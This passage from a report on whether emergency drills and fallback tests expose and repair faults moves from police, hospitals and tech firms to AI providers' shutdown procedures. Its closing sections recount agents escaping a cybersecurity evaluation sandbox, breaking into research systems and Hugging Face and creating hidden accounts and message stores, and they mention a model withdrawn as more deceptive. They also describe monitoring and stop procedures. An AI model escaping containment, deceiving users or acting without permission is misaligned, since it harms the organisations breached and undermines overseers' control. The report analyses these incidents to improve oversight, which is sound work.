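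Winchester Accord therefore forecast the failure accurately, and did so much better than the test results in banking or computing. It identified the role that would fail, how it would fail and which service would arrive late as a result. A failed exercise can be stronger evidence than a passed one, provided that nobody repairs the fault in the meantime. Greater Manchester Police now agree that nobody repaired this one. Their chief constable, Stephen Watson, apologised in 2022 and said that the force "did not act upon learning from previous exercises" that could have reduced the burden on the officer.

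### Why the hospitals repaired their faults and the police did not

The time available does not explain the difference, because hospital staff had less than two months to act on what they had learned from Socrates, while the police had a year to act on Winchester Accord.

Whether a fault gets repaired probably depends on the kind of repair it needs. Skryabina and colleagues use a distinction from organisational research between single-loop learning, in which people fix the particular thing that went wrong, and double-loop learning, in which they also question the assumptions and policies behind it. In the hospitals, they saw plenty of single-loop learning, as people changed their own practice or something under their control, but little clear sign of double-loop learning. A blood bank can quickly fix its own procedure, but taking tasks away from the Force Duty Officer meant redesigning the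 force's command structure, finding more staff and agreeing the changes with other services.

The fault also involved more than one organisation. The fire service suffered the delay and could see the cause, but only the police could remove it. Fletcher could send an email and suggest a course, but nothing in the evidence indicates that anyone had the authority to insist.

By the night of the attack, the police force had three plans for Operation Plato, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which one applied. Saunders found similar problems across the emergency services. Some people who needed the plans did not know them, some plans were unclear, and people knew and understood others but did not act on them. Writing another plan is a common response to a bad exercise, but it can look like a repair without fixing the fault.

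Senior officers did not check either, and almost every senior commander told the inquiry that it was not their job to make sure that subordinates had done what they should. In at least two of the services, this left single points of failure, where one person's omission could go unnoticed. If a more senior officer had asked Sexton whether he had told the fire service, the omission could have lasted minutes instead of hours.

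Ledbury and colleagues found that 13 of their 22 articles (59%) reported changes that the organisers had made or planned to make. The true rate of repair might be higher, because an article may appear before organisers make the repairs, or may leave them out. It might also be lower, because the 59% includes planned changes, and some of the articles did not say what the changes were. Ledbury and colleagues suspect that organisers put so much work into staging an exercise that they come to treat it as the end of the job. A rule that requires an exercise every year or every three years gives them another reason to do so.

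An official review led by Lord Kerslake found in 2018 that counter-terrorism exercises had helped the Manchester Arena's operating company on the night of the attack there, Professional Security reports. The review also credited a rehearsed plan and clear leadership for the support given at the Etihad, another venue in the city.

Kerslake's review shows that even real emergencies can be hard to learn from. It praised the joint working principles that British emergency services are meant to follow in a major incident. Four years later Saunders found that these had failed on the night, commanders had not met in one place and communication between the services had been ineffective. The findings may differ partly because Kerslake had wrong information. The police had told him they could show that Sexton had passed on the Operation Plato declaration. He had not, and more than nine months after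 the attack senior police leaders still hadn't realised this.

### What changed after the attack

Some repairs were quick. According to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's list of its changes since 2017, the emergency services had a shared radio channel within nine days of the bombing, which their control rooms test three times a day. In June 2017 they got a dedicated phone line to the Force Duty Officer. The fire service also changed its control room's instructions so that a commander goes to the scene automatically.

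A phone line and a radio channel make it easier to pass on one vital fact, though they do not reduce the number of tasks the officer has to perform. The services could have set up both after Winchester Accord, but they became urgent only after a disaster. The exercise had given much the same information a year earlier, without any deaths.

The police changes took longer. The force says it has moved its control room to a single site with more staff and better training, and improved how it reviews critical incidents. It also says its reviewed and tested plans have since proved useful in several real major incidents. It gives no figures, and it has an obvious interest in making this claim after just apologising for its planning, but real incidents are at least the right kind of evidence to cite.

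Several of Saunders's recommendations were meant to ensure that faults are repaired once they are found. He wanted the government to ensure that national and local systems record the lessons of every exercise involving more than one service, and that changes follow where needed. He also recommended that local resilience forums, in which the emergency services and other bodies plan together, oversee the review of major exercises and serious incidents in their areas. This would make somebody responsible for faults that no single organisation is responsible for now. He asked the government to consider independent inspection of the forums themselves, which seems wise, although an inspector's warning to the police in 2016 did no more good than the exercise had.

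### Failing to find and failing to act

The Tokyo Stock Exchange and Greater Manchester Police had both rehearsed for emergencies, but both still had problems in a real one. The exchange did not know that its storage device would fail to switch over, because it had not tested the type of failure that would have revealed this. A better test would have helped the exchange but not the police, who already knew that the Force Duty Officer could be overloaded.

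The reliability formula used earlier for standby generators can include this difference. If the organisation repairs only a share r of the faults its tests find, the effective coverage falls from c to c × r, because a known fault left in place does the same damage as an unknown one. In the earlier example, a backup with monthly tests, 90% coverage and an overhaul every ten years had a 2.7% chance of being broken when needed, assuming that staff repaired every fault they found. If they repaired 59%, a figure borrowed from Ledbury and colleagues purely as an illustration, the effective coverage would fall to 53% and the chance of finding the backup broken would rise to roughly 12%. Improving the test to catch every fault would lower this only to about 10%, while repairing everything the existing test found would return it to 2.7%.

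Faults found in generator tests rarely go unrepaired, because a machine that will not start is plainly broken and someone has the job of fixing it. Faults in staffing, authority and communication go unrepaired much more often, and can remain for years after a report notes them. Repairs are also less likely when they are expensive and the emergency seems remote.

Repeated tests can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. In SIFMA's industry test, the recurring faults appear at different firms from one test to the next, as they would if each firm repaired its own. In Manchester, the same fault appeared in the same role in the exercises of May 2016 and March 2017. A fault that recurs in the same place suggests that the organisation has not acted or that its repair did not work, and a third exercise would add little to what it already knows.

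Outsiders can seldom check whether the faults found in a drill were repaired. An organisation usually announces that it held an exercise, and sometimes that the exercise went well, but it does not usually publish the faults, who is responsible for each one, or when someone tested the repair. Without those details, a customer or regulator can't tell a hospital that fixed its blood supply in a few weeks from a police force that had heard the same warning three times.

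## Do unannounced, live or harsher tests find more?

The organiser of a scheduled test normally decides in advance when it will happen, what will break and how much work the backup will carry. These decisions make the test easier than an emergency, and some organisations give up one or more of them. They keep the date secret, let a computer or a hired attacker choose the fault, or put real customers on the backup. Such tests probably expose more hidden faults than scripted ones, but few organisations publish counts of the faults they find, and much of the evidence comes from the people who run the tests.

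### Breaking parts of a running service

Netflix runs its service as many small programs, each with one job, such as searching for titles or remembering where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers write fallbacks for the less essential programs. If the program that remembers a viewer's place fails, for example, the video can start from the beginning. But fallback code rarely runs, so it is a likely place for hidden faults.

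Netflix looks for these faults by fault injection, deliberately causing a failure and watching how the rest of the system responds. It began with Chaos Monkey, a tool that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), all of the company's engineers now routinely design their programs to survive the loss of a machine.

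*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later tool that works more like a clinical trial. Suppose engineers want to know whether people can still watch videos when the program that remembers their place fails. The tool sets up two small copies of the servers that call this program and sends a random 1% of users to each. For one group, it makes every call to the program fail. It compares how many people in each group manage to start a video, and stops early if the group with the fault is doing much worse.

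Testing on live traffic increases coverage because the fallback has to serve real users on real devices. Frequent repetition also matters because Netflix engineers change code and settings hundreds of times a day, so a clean result soon goes out of date.

Basiri and colleagues report that the experiments exposed several wrongly set timeouts (how long a program waits for an answer before giving up) and some programs that were more essential than their owners had intended. In one experiment, engineers delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds. The timeout was so long that waiting requests used up all the available capacity, and for a while every request got the fallback.

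The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, report finding "several" faults but give no total and no outage rates from before and after. They found some of the mismatched timeouts without any experiment, by displaying the settings side by side. A team of one to four engineers built the platform in about three years, a modest cost for a large company.

The tool can only imitate failures its designers thought of. In one experiment, engineers made a program return errors, and the system coped well. In a real incident, all of that program's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them, which the experiment had not imitated. The Tokyo Stock Exchange made a similar mistake when it tested one way a storage device could fail and assumed that this covered the others.

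The automated version also skips any experiment it rates as unsafe, such as breaking a program that has no fallback. This is sensible, but it leaves out some of the failures that would hurt customers most. The experiments are limited to 5% of a region's traffic in total, so they can't show what happens when everyone uses the fallback at once.

### Google's staged disasters

Google's annual disaster tests, which began in 2006 according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, are much broader. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes how a technical team designs the large outages and reviews smaller tests proposed by other teams. Every test needs a plan for reversing it. Over several days, the team takes down live systems while a command centre watches for unintended effects. The organisers also stop key experts and managers from helping, because a real disaster could make them unreachable.

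One year the organisers simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They shut down a local data centre, and some teams moved their services to their own workstations. The organisers then disconnected the Mountain View campus too, as an earthquake might have done, and those services also failed. The outage had also broken the password-checking systems, so most teams could not log in to their computers.

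Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent work, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that was down. A tool for tracking approvals successfully failed over to another site, so a test of its failover alone would have passed, but the tool was useless there because all the approvers were in Mountain View.

The clearest before-and-after figures concern the emergency phone conference. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. Krishnan says that staff fixed several of the earthquake problems by the next test, but gives no total. In the latest exercise Krishnan describes, Google took down several groups of servers and some offices without notice, and staff handled most of the scenarios "painlessly". An outsider can't tell whether Google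 had become more resilient or the scenarios were easier.

These tests occupy hundreds of staff for several days and have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue, though Krishnan does not say how much revenue was lost.

### Running on the backup for days

A firm can also run its real business from the backup site for a while. On a planned date, it switches its customers over, stays through at least one full cycle of busy hours and overnight processing, and then switches back. If two sites take turns running the business, most faults in either will show up during ordinary work.

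These tests mainly add time. As with nuclear plants' diesel generators, some faults appear only in a long run, and they can be in procedures as well as machines. When Google simulated a long power cut at a data centre, the site had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. The staff didn't know where to find Google's written procedure for emergency spending. Krishnan says they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. A half-hour generator test would not have used enough fuel to reveal this problem.

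Netflix runs a similar exercise, called Chaos Kong, every month. It rents servers from Amazon in three regions, and in the exercise it redirects users from one region to the others and checks whether people can still start videos. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so the region it leaves is still healthy. Basiri and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that this is a simulation, chosen as a compromise between realism and risk. They don't report recovery times. The closest thing to a published comparison is still Cloudflare's. Its control plane recovered far faster from the second of two power failures less than five months apart, but by then Cloudflare had done a lot of other engineering work as well as a live test.

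For stock exchanges there is even less to go on, because the SEC did not require live trading from backup sites.

### Drills without warning

Between January and June 2026, actors pretending to have bird flu visited 69 emergency departments, clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. They coughed, reported a fever and used cosmetics and petroleum jelly to imitate an eye infection. If staff asked about contact with sick people, the actors described trying to save a sick duck in Central Park. They timed the staff's response and revealed the drill at the end. The organisers then held a debriefing and sent each site a report.

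In *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026) counted a drill as successful if staff gave the patient a mask and put them in a separate room, however long this took. Staff did so in 44 of 73 drills (60%).

| What staff did | Emergency departments (42 drills) | Hospital outpatient clinics (19) | Urgent care centres (12) |
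|---|---|---|---|
| Told the patient to wear a mask | 86% | 84% | 67% |
| Put the patient in a separate room | 57% | 84% | 100% |
| Did both | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Clinician wore all the recommended protection | 27% | 33% | 8% |

Staff asked about travel in 80% of the drills, but at triage they asked about sick or dead animals in only 10%. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that the screening questions still reflect diseases that arrive with travellers. In more than a third of drills, staff did not identify the patient as at risk of bird flu, although the actors had instructions to mention the duck to the clinician if nobody asked.

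New York City had run similar drills a decade earlier, with actors who reported recent travel and symptoms of measles or MERS. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) found that emergency departments masked and isolated the patient in 78% of 95 drills, compared with 55% in 2026. Chance would not easily explain the gap, but the two rounds did not cover all the same hospitals, and the 2026 scenario was probably harder because the patient hadn't travelled.

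These results are much more informative than a list of passes, but they may still overstate how prepared the hospitals were. Sites volunteered, coordinators received a handout on bird flu after scheduling a drill, and Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that some staff may have known about the drills in advance.

Unannounced tests can also be so easy that nearly everyone passes. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports 49 successes out of 50 in unannounced drills at 41 New York health centres. Staff passed if they gave the patient a mask or referred them to the medical team over a possible infection, which is a reasonable first step to check.

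A drill for sudden mass casualties is harder to keep secret. Waxman, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness*, developed a drill with little notice because most hospital exercises are "highly choreographed". Hospital leaders choose a week, and only one insider knows the day. Outside assessors arrive at the emergency department, announce that a bomb has gone off nearby, and hand over a list of new casualties every 15 minutes. To clear a bed, staff have to name a specific place elsewhere in the hospital for the patient. In seven pilot exercises, the emergency department and the hospital's command centre almost always had trouble keeping each other informed. Since no patients actually move, the exercise can't reveal a broken lift or a shortage of porters.

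US regulators also test oil spill response without warning. BSEE, the federal offshore safety regulator, chooses a company and watches it respond to a simulated spill. POGO, a watchdog group, describes one exercise in which crews deploying their equipment ran into unexpectedly shallow water. A tabletop exercise would have missed this unless someone happened to know the depth.

The fairest comparison of surprise and announced checks comes from a related field, hospital inspections. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors found similar levels of compliance in both groups. The trial was small, and if each hospital counts as one observation, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

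Inspections also differ from emergency tests because inspectors check many things that a hospital can't change in a few weeks, whereas a receptionist needs only a day's notice to reread the instructions on masks. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that surprise always reveals more. Accreditation bodies have cut the notice they give anyway. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, the main US accreditor introduced unannounced visits in 2006, and Australia now requires short-notice assessments for all hospitals.

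### Simulated attacks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to let professional hackers attack them at least every three years. These threat-led penetration tests follow a framework that the ECB (2025) maintains, partly so that firms don't have to repeat similar tests under different national rules.

*The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, from Securify, a company that carries out such tests, describes the steps. The firm being tested first agrees which of its critical functions the test will cover. Specialists study who might attack those functions and how, and use their findings to write scenarios. A "red team" then carries out the attacks on the firm's live systems, while the firm's defenders, the "blue team", are not told about the test. Afterwards the two teams replay the attack together, and the board discusses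 the findings.

The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an anonymous guide to the rules. Securify estimates that the whole process takes about nine months. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, says that most first tests take around six months and that outside providers often charge more than £200,000. Both companies have something to sell, so their figures are rough guides.

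The blue team has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is, the step that delayed the ECB in 2025. But because the red team must stop short of real damage, it can show that an attacker could reach the payment system, but not how long the bank would take to rebuild it.

Public documents about these tests mostly cover procedure. Firms have good reason to keep their weaknesses secret, so outsiders can't tell how many weaknesses each test finds, or whether the next test, three years later, finds fewer.

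### What happens when everyone needs help

In all these tests, everything outside the test keeps working normally. When Netflix moves its users out of a region, Amazon's other customers stay where they are. If three regions share the load equally, losing one raises the load on each of the other two by half. A single customer can probably rent the extra servers from Amazon's spare stock. If the region really failed, thousands of customers would try to rent servers within the same hour, and a monthly exercise by one of them does not test whether Amazon would have enough for them all.

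During its test, Google's data centre could buy diesel because its neighbours weren't buying any. An emergency department that isolates one coughing actor in 11 minutes might have no free room for the thirtieth real patient. Attack simulations test one bank at a time, but an attacker who breaks into a shared software supplier could reach many banks at once.

Harsher tests are therefore better at revealing faults inside an organisation than common-cause failures across organisations. Google's simulated earthquake came closest to testing a common-cause failure because it removed a site, its staff and its network together, but Google owned everything it switched off.

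### When the test does the damage

The worst accident in the history of nuclear power, at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, happened during a test of emergency power. Engineers wanted to know whether, if the plant lost its normal supply, a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling equipment until the emergency generators started. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they had tried this the year before and the voltage had fallen too quickly, so they were now testing new voltage regulators. Retesting after an attempted repair is normally good practice.

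The Chernobyl test plan called for the reactor to run at 700 megawatts of heat. On April 26, 1986, its power dropped to 30 megawatts, and the operators could only get it back up to 200. They ran the test anyway, with almost all the control rods withdrawn and the reactor highly unstable. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that reinserting the rods was probably a decisive factor in the accident, because a design flaw meant they could briefly increase the reaction before slowing it.

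Engineers had discovered this flaw at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The IAEA's advisers first put most of the blame on the operators, but later gave more weight to the design. They also list ordinary faults, such as a failed pump or a broken fuel channel, that could have set off an almost identical accident, so the test was one of several possible triggers for an existing hazard. But the operators had put the reactor in such a dangerous state to carry out the test, and the advisers still criticise them because they "did not stop and think" when the plan failed. The advisers recommend stopping any test that can't go to plan and reviewing the changes properly before trying again.

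Hawaii's false missile alert of January 13, 2018 came from a drill meant to be a surprise. A night supervisor at the state's emergency agency decided to test the day staff just as they were starting work, because this would be a difficult time to respond. According to *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), an official account from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the day supervisor thought the drill was for the night staff and was not there to oversee it. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill". One officer, who reported hearing only "this is not a drill", sent a real alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state at 8:07 a.m.

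The same software sent both tests and real alerts, with the same confirmation question, and one person could send either. The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert, so it took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reports that the agency had run six missile drills in the previous eight days. The FCC concluded that the frequent drills and the lack of safeguards together made a false alert more likely.

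The agency responded by requiring two officers to approve each alert, preparing a correction message and giving supervisors advance notice of every drill. The FCC also recommended that drills stop using the phrase "This is not a drill", according to WLRN (2018). Staff could have made all these changes after a tabletop exercise on what would happen if they sent the wrong message.

Rough arithmetic shows when frequent live tests are worth the risk. Suppose a backup develops a fault once every twenty years on average, the organisation needs it once every ten years, and a test finds every fault. Suppose also that a backup failure in an emergency does 100 units of damage, and each live test has a 1% chance of causing an outage that does 10 units.

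With annual tests, the expected damage is 0.35 units a year, of which 0.25 comes from emergencies and 0.1 from the tests themselves. Monthly tests cut the damage from emergencies to 0.02 but raise the damage from tests to 1.2, so the total is more than three times as high. If each test affects only 1% of customers and does 1% of the damage, the total is lower with monthly tests, at about 0.03 units a year compared with 0.25 with annual ones.

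Small tests are therefore safe enough to repeat often, but the calculation wrongly assumes that they find as much as large ones. An organisation probably needs many small tests and an occasional large one. Google arrived at a similar arrangement. Krishnan says teams should test routine failovers continuously and save complicated failures for the annual event, when everyone who might be needed is already on hand.

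### Interruptions and embarrassment

Google also started small. In its first exercises the disaster was only theoretical, and the tests that teams wrote for their own services had to be safe. Krishnan admits that some of these tests weren't very useful, but they persuaded teams to join in. For riskier tests, the command centre can reverse the change or fix the problem. Netflix stops experiments automatically and runs them only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, when engineers are at work. The stop signal is imperfect because a single faulty device can produce a burst of errors, and engineers had to raise the threshold substantially to avoid false alarms.

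Hospitals have more to lose from an interruption than a video service does. The bird flu drills involved one patient and ended within two hours. The mass-casualty exercise lasts 75 minutes and needs as few as two people from the emergency department. Several hospitals still refused to take part, and some that agreed were anxious beforehand. Their leaders' concern was reasonable. An exercise with two players avoids most of the disruption because most of the hospital does not take part.

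Exchanges can't easily copy Netflix's solution. A share has one opening auction, and the price depends on everyone's orders, so an exchange could not send a random 1% of orders to its backup without creating a second market. The objection that live tests might put erroneous orders into the market is therefore stronger for exchanges than for most other businesses. An exchange could start by testing a few lightly traded shares for a day, but this would not reveal a flaw like the one in Nasdaq's price feed, which appeared only under extreme traffic.

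Organisations may also avoid tests they expect to fail. When Netflix first offered its experiment tool, only a few teams used it regularly, even with help from the engineers who had built it. Basiri and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of running experiments on live traffic. Netflix then had a central team generate and run the experiments. DORA solves the problem more directly by making the test compulsory.

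A promise not to assign blame can also help. Krishnan argues that a company should fix the fault rather than reprimand the person or team responsible. As a condition of the pilots, the developers of the mass-casualty exercise agreed not to keep records of how individual hospitals performed. This probably brought in hospitals that would otherwise have stayed away, but it also means that patients and regulators can't learn which ones struggled.

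A Google rule might ease this conflict. A team that knows its service could not survive a test can "prefail" by admitting the weakness, and the organisers then leave the service running. No team can claim a pass in advance. A regulator that asked firms, in confidence, for a list of their prefailed services would learn more than it could from a 98% success rate, and could check a year later which services were still listed.

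## What fallback and shutdown procedures do AI providers have, and have they been tested?

An AI provider runs AI models that other organisations use. In an emergency, it may have to keep serving its customers, withdraw a model from them, or stop work inside its own company. These tasks depend on different things, so a provider can be well prepared for one and badly prepared for another.

### Serving, withdrawing and stopping

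A fallback procedure keeps a service going when the usual model is unavailable. A customer's request normally goes to a server running a copy of the model. If that server fails, the provider's software sends the request to another copy. If too few copies are left, the software can switch to an older or smaller model.

All of this takes spare chips. Suppose a provider spreads its work evenly over ten sites and normally uses 90% of its capacity. If it loses one site, the other nine can just meet demand. If it loses two, it falls short by about 11% of demand. It could make up the shortfall by sending about 22% of requests to a model that needs half as many chips per request, provided that this model is loaded and ready.

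Customers can also write their software to call a second provider, but then they have to check that instructions tuned for one model still work on another.

Providers withdraw a model when the model itself is the problem. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, explores contingency plans for when risk management before release falls short. In the simplest version, engineers redirect customers' requests to an earlier model. This works only if they have kept that model working and can control everywhere the newer one runs, including at cloud companies that resell it.

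A provider may need to stop training runs or groups of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a command line. Staff have to notice that something is wrong, find the jobs responsible, end them and keep them from restarting. They may also have to cancel passwords that the agents hold and track down other copies of the model. Stopping this work depends on whether engineers can reach the controls and whether the person who receives the alarm is allowed to act on it. Spare capacity hardly matters, since no customer is waiting.

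### The outage of December 11, 2024

On December 10, 2024, OpenAI tested a new server-monitoring tool on a small group of its servers and found no problems. The next day the same tool brought down ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The outage lasted four hours and 22 minutes, from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

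OpenAI runs its servers in hundreds of groups called clusters. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the servers, and a data plane, which serves customers. The new tool made every server send demanding requests to the control plane, and these requests took more computing power to process in larger clusters. The test cluster was too small for this to matter. In the largest clusters, thousands of servers sent requests at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

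The data plane was supposed to run largely on its own. But OpenAI's programs found one another through DNS, the address lookup system that also failed at Facebook in 2021, and DNS depended on the control plane. Servers kept temporary copies of recent addresses, which hid the problem for up to 20 minutes while OpenAI deployed the tool to the remaining clusters.

Alerts went off at 3:13, three minutes before customers were affected, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16. They had to remove the tool to fix the fault, but they could do this only through the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to access.

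Engineers tried shrinking the clusters, blocking other requests to the control plane and adding servers to it, all at once. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last one three hours after that. So most of the outage came from engineers losing the tool they needed for the repair.

Having hundreds of clusters protects well against a fault in one of them, because engineers can move customers to the others. They began moving customers at 3:27. But the tool had gone to every cluster within half an hour and disabled the control plane in most of the large ones, so this was a common-cause failure. Some clusters then had trouble restarting because many programs tried to download what they needed at once. Cloudflare had experienced a similar surge in 2023.

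The fault was an unplanned test of API customers' own fallbacks. Switching to another OpenAI model would not have helped, since the fault affected all of OpenAI's services. Customers needed a different provider or a way of working without AI.

OpenAI said it would build an emergency way to reach the control plane under any circumstances. It also promised to deliberately run the data plane without its control plane, release bad changes to check that its systems reverse them, and hold regular exercises in which engineers replace a whole cluster as fast as they can. These tests are well chosen because each one imitates something that went wrong on December 11. But OpenAI described them only as plans, so customers can't tell from the write-up whether the tests took place or how long it takes to replace a cluster.

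### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

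According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the issue narrow.

The technical side of the withdrawal seems to have gone smoothly. The suspension began the same day, so Anthropic switched off both models within about seven hours of receiving the order. But American customers lost the models too, because the order covered foreign nationals and Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to tell which of its users they were. Testing only whether a model could be switched off would not have revealed this weakness.

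The fallback was less satisfactory. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, but a writer at the technology site ServeTheHome reported that one of his software projects stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the task. This is one user's experience, and customers with easier tasks may have barely noticed the change. It does show that a fallback model can run normally and still be unsuitable for a particular job, which a test would miss if it checked only whether the model responds.

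Anthropic restored the models on July 1. According to McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, the suspension lasted 19 days, and access returned first through Anthropic's own products, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

Anthropic's engineers could not shorten the suspension by working faster. Fortune (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent the previous two weeks working with the company. Contingency plans for computing usually assume a fault that somebody can repair within hours or days. A business whose staff can do a model's work by hand for an afternoon may not be able to do so for 19 days.

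According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI also voluntarily paused employees' access to an internal model built for long tasks in July 2026, after seeing kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not covered. It restored limited access after writing new tests and adding monitoring.

In October OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead without the user's permission.

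Both decisions reflect well on OpenAI, but they were easier than withdrawing a model from the public. The internal model had few users, and nobody outside the company depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither these decisions nor a government-ordered suspension shows how quickly a provider would withdraw a popular product because of its own doubts.

### How OpenAI noticed its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's findings, published in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, give an unusually detailed record of a real shutdown.

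Staff had seen signs of trouble well before they stopped anything.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent going beyond its permitted internet access | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not know what this meant |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
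| July 5 | An internal software service had failed, and responders found evidence of tampering | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | They began stopping the evaluation the same day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, on its own, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

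OpenAI already had a better detector, a set of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

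But a better detector would not have solved the whole problem. On June 27 the alert worked and responders found the right evaluation, yet the people who received this information advised against a stop.

OpenAI, like Greater Manchester Police before the arena bombing, had a correct warning and did not act on it. The company now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

However, stopping the evaluation on June 27 might only have delayed the break-in unless staff had also understood why the agents were behaving this way. The July 5 responders treated what they found as a security incident, closed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the evaluations two days later, but the agents then found another way out.

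### How long it took to stop them

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours later. While responders were still investigating, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

In the first hours of July 20, after the runs were stopped, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI also blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere in the company and reduced the research systems' internet access.

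By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the activity, and they locked away the model files. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On July 29 staff shut down one more version from the same family. It had been receiving little traffic, and they had found it only after the July 23 report.

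The shutdown therefore took ten days from the alert. Staff spent most of that time finding everything that needed stopping. A company that trains many versions of a model, and builds new models from old ones, needs an up-to-date list of what is running and where. OpenAI could have found the gap in its list by timing, on an ordinary day, how long staff took to locate every copy of a harmless family of models.

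OpenAI also paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, and cleared each kind of work individually before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in August.

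OpenAI says this caused great cost and delay to its research but did not affect its products or customers' data. The 2024 outage was different in that important respect. Unlike an exchange or a hospital, a provider can stop its own training run for an hour as a test without putting customers at risk. It loses some computing time and may frustrate its researchers. Stopping internal work is therefore the easiest of the three jobs to rehearse on the real systems.

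### A time limit for deciding

OpenAI has since changed what happens when responders are unsure. A new monitoring system runs simple detectors continuously on a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

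The European Central Bank had no such time limit during its slow failover in February 2025. The rule also makes stopping the default response to the most serious alerts unless somebody can show that they are wrong, whereas in June the evaluation continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The June 27 alert was genuine, so if the system had ranked it as severe, staff following the new rule would have been expected to pause the run even though they thought it unnecessary.

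OpenAI has tested the first half of this procedure. It replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring, and in the replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the decision took another 30 minutes, responders would have had at least 29 hours to carry out the stop.

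The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI says it had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of conduct. A real event in September is more convincing evidence. During training, a model used a misconfigured setting to reach the internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

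Both results concern how quickly OpenAI notices a problem. In July, noticing was only part of the delay. Responders then took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation and ten days to finish. Replaying old records can't measure either of these times, because the recorded activity has already ended.

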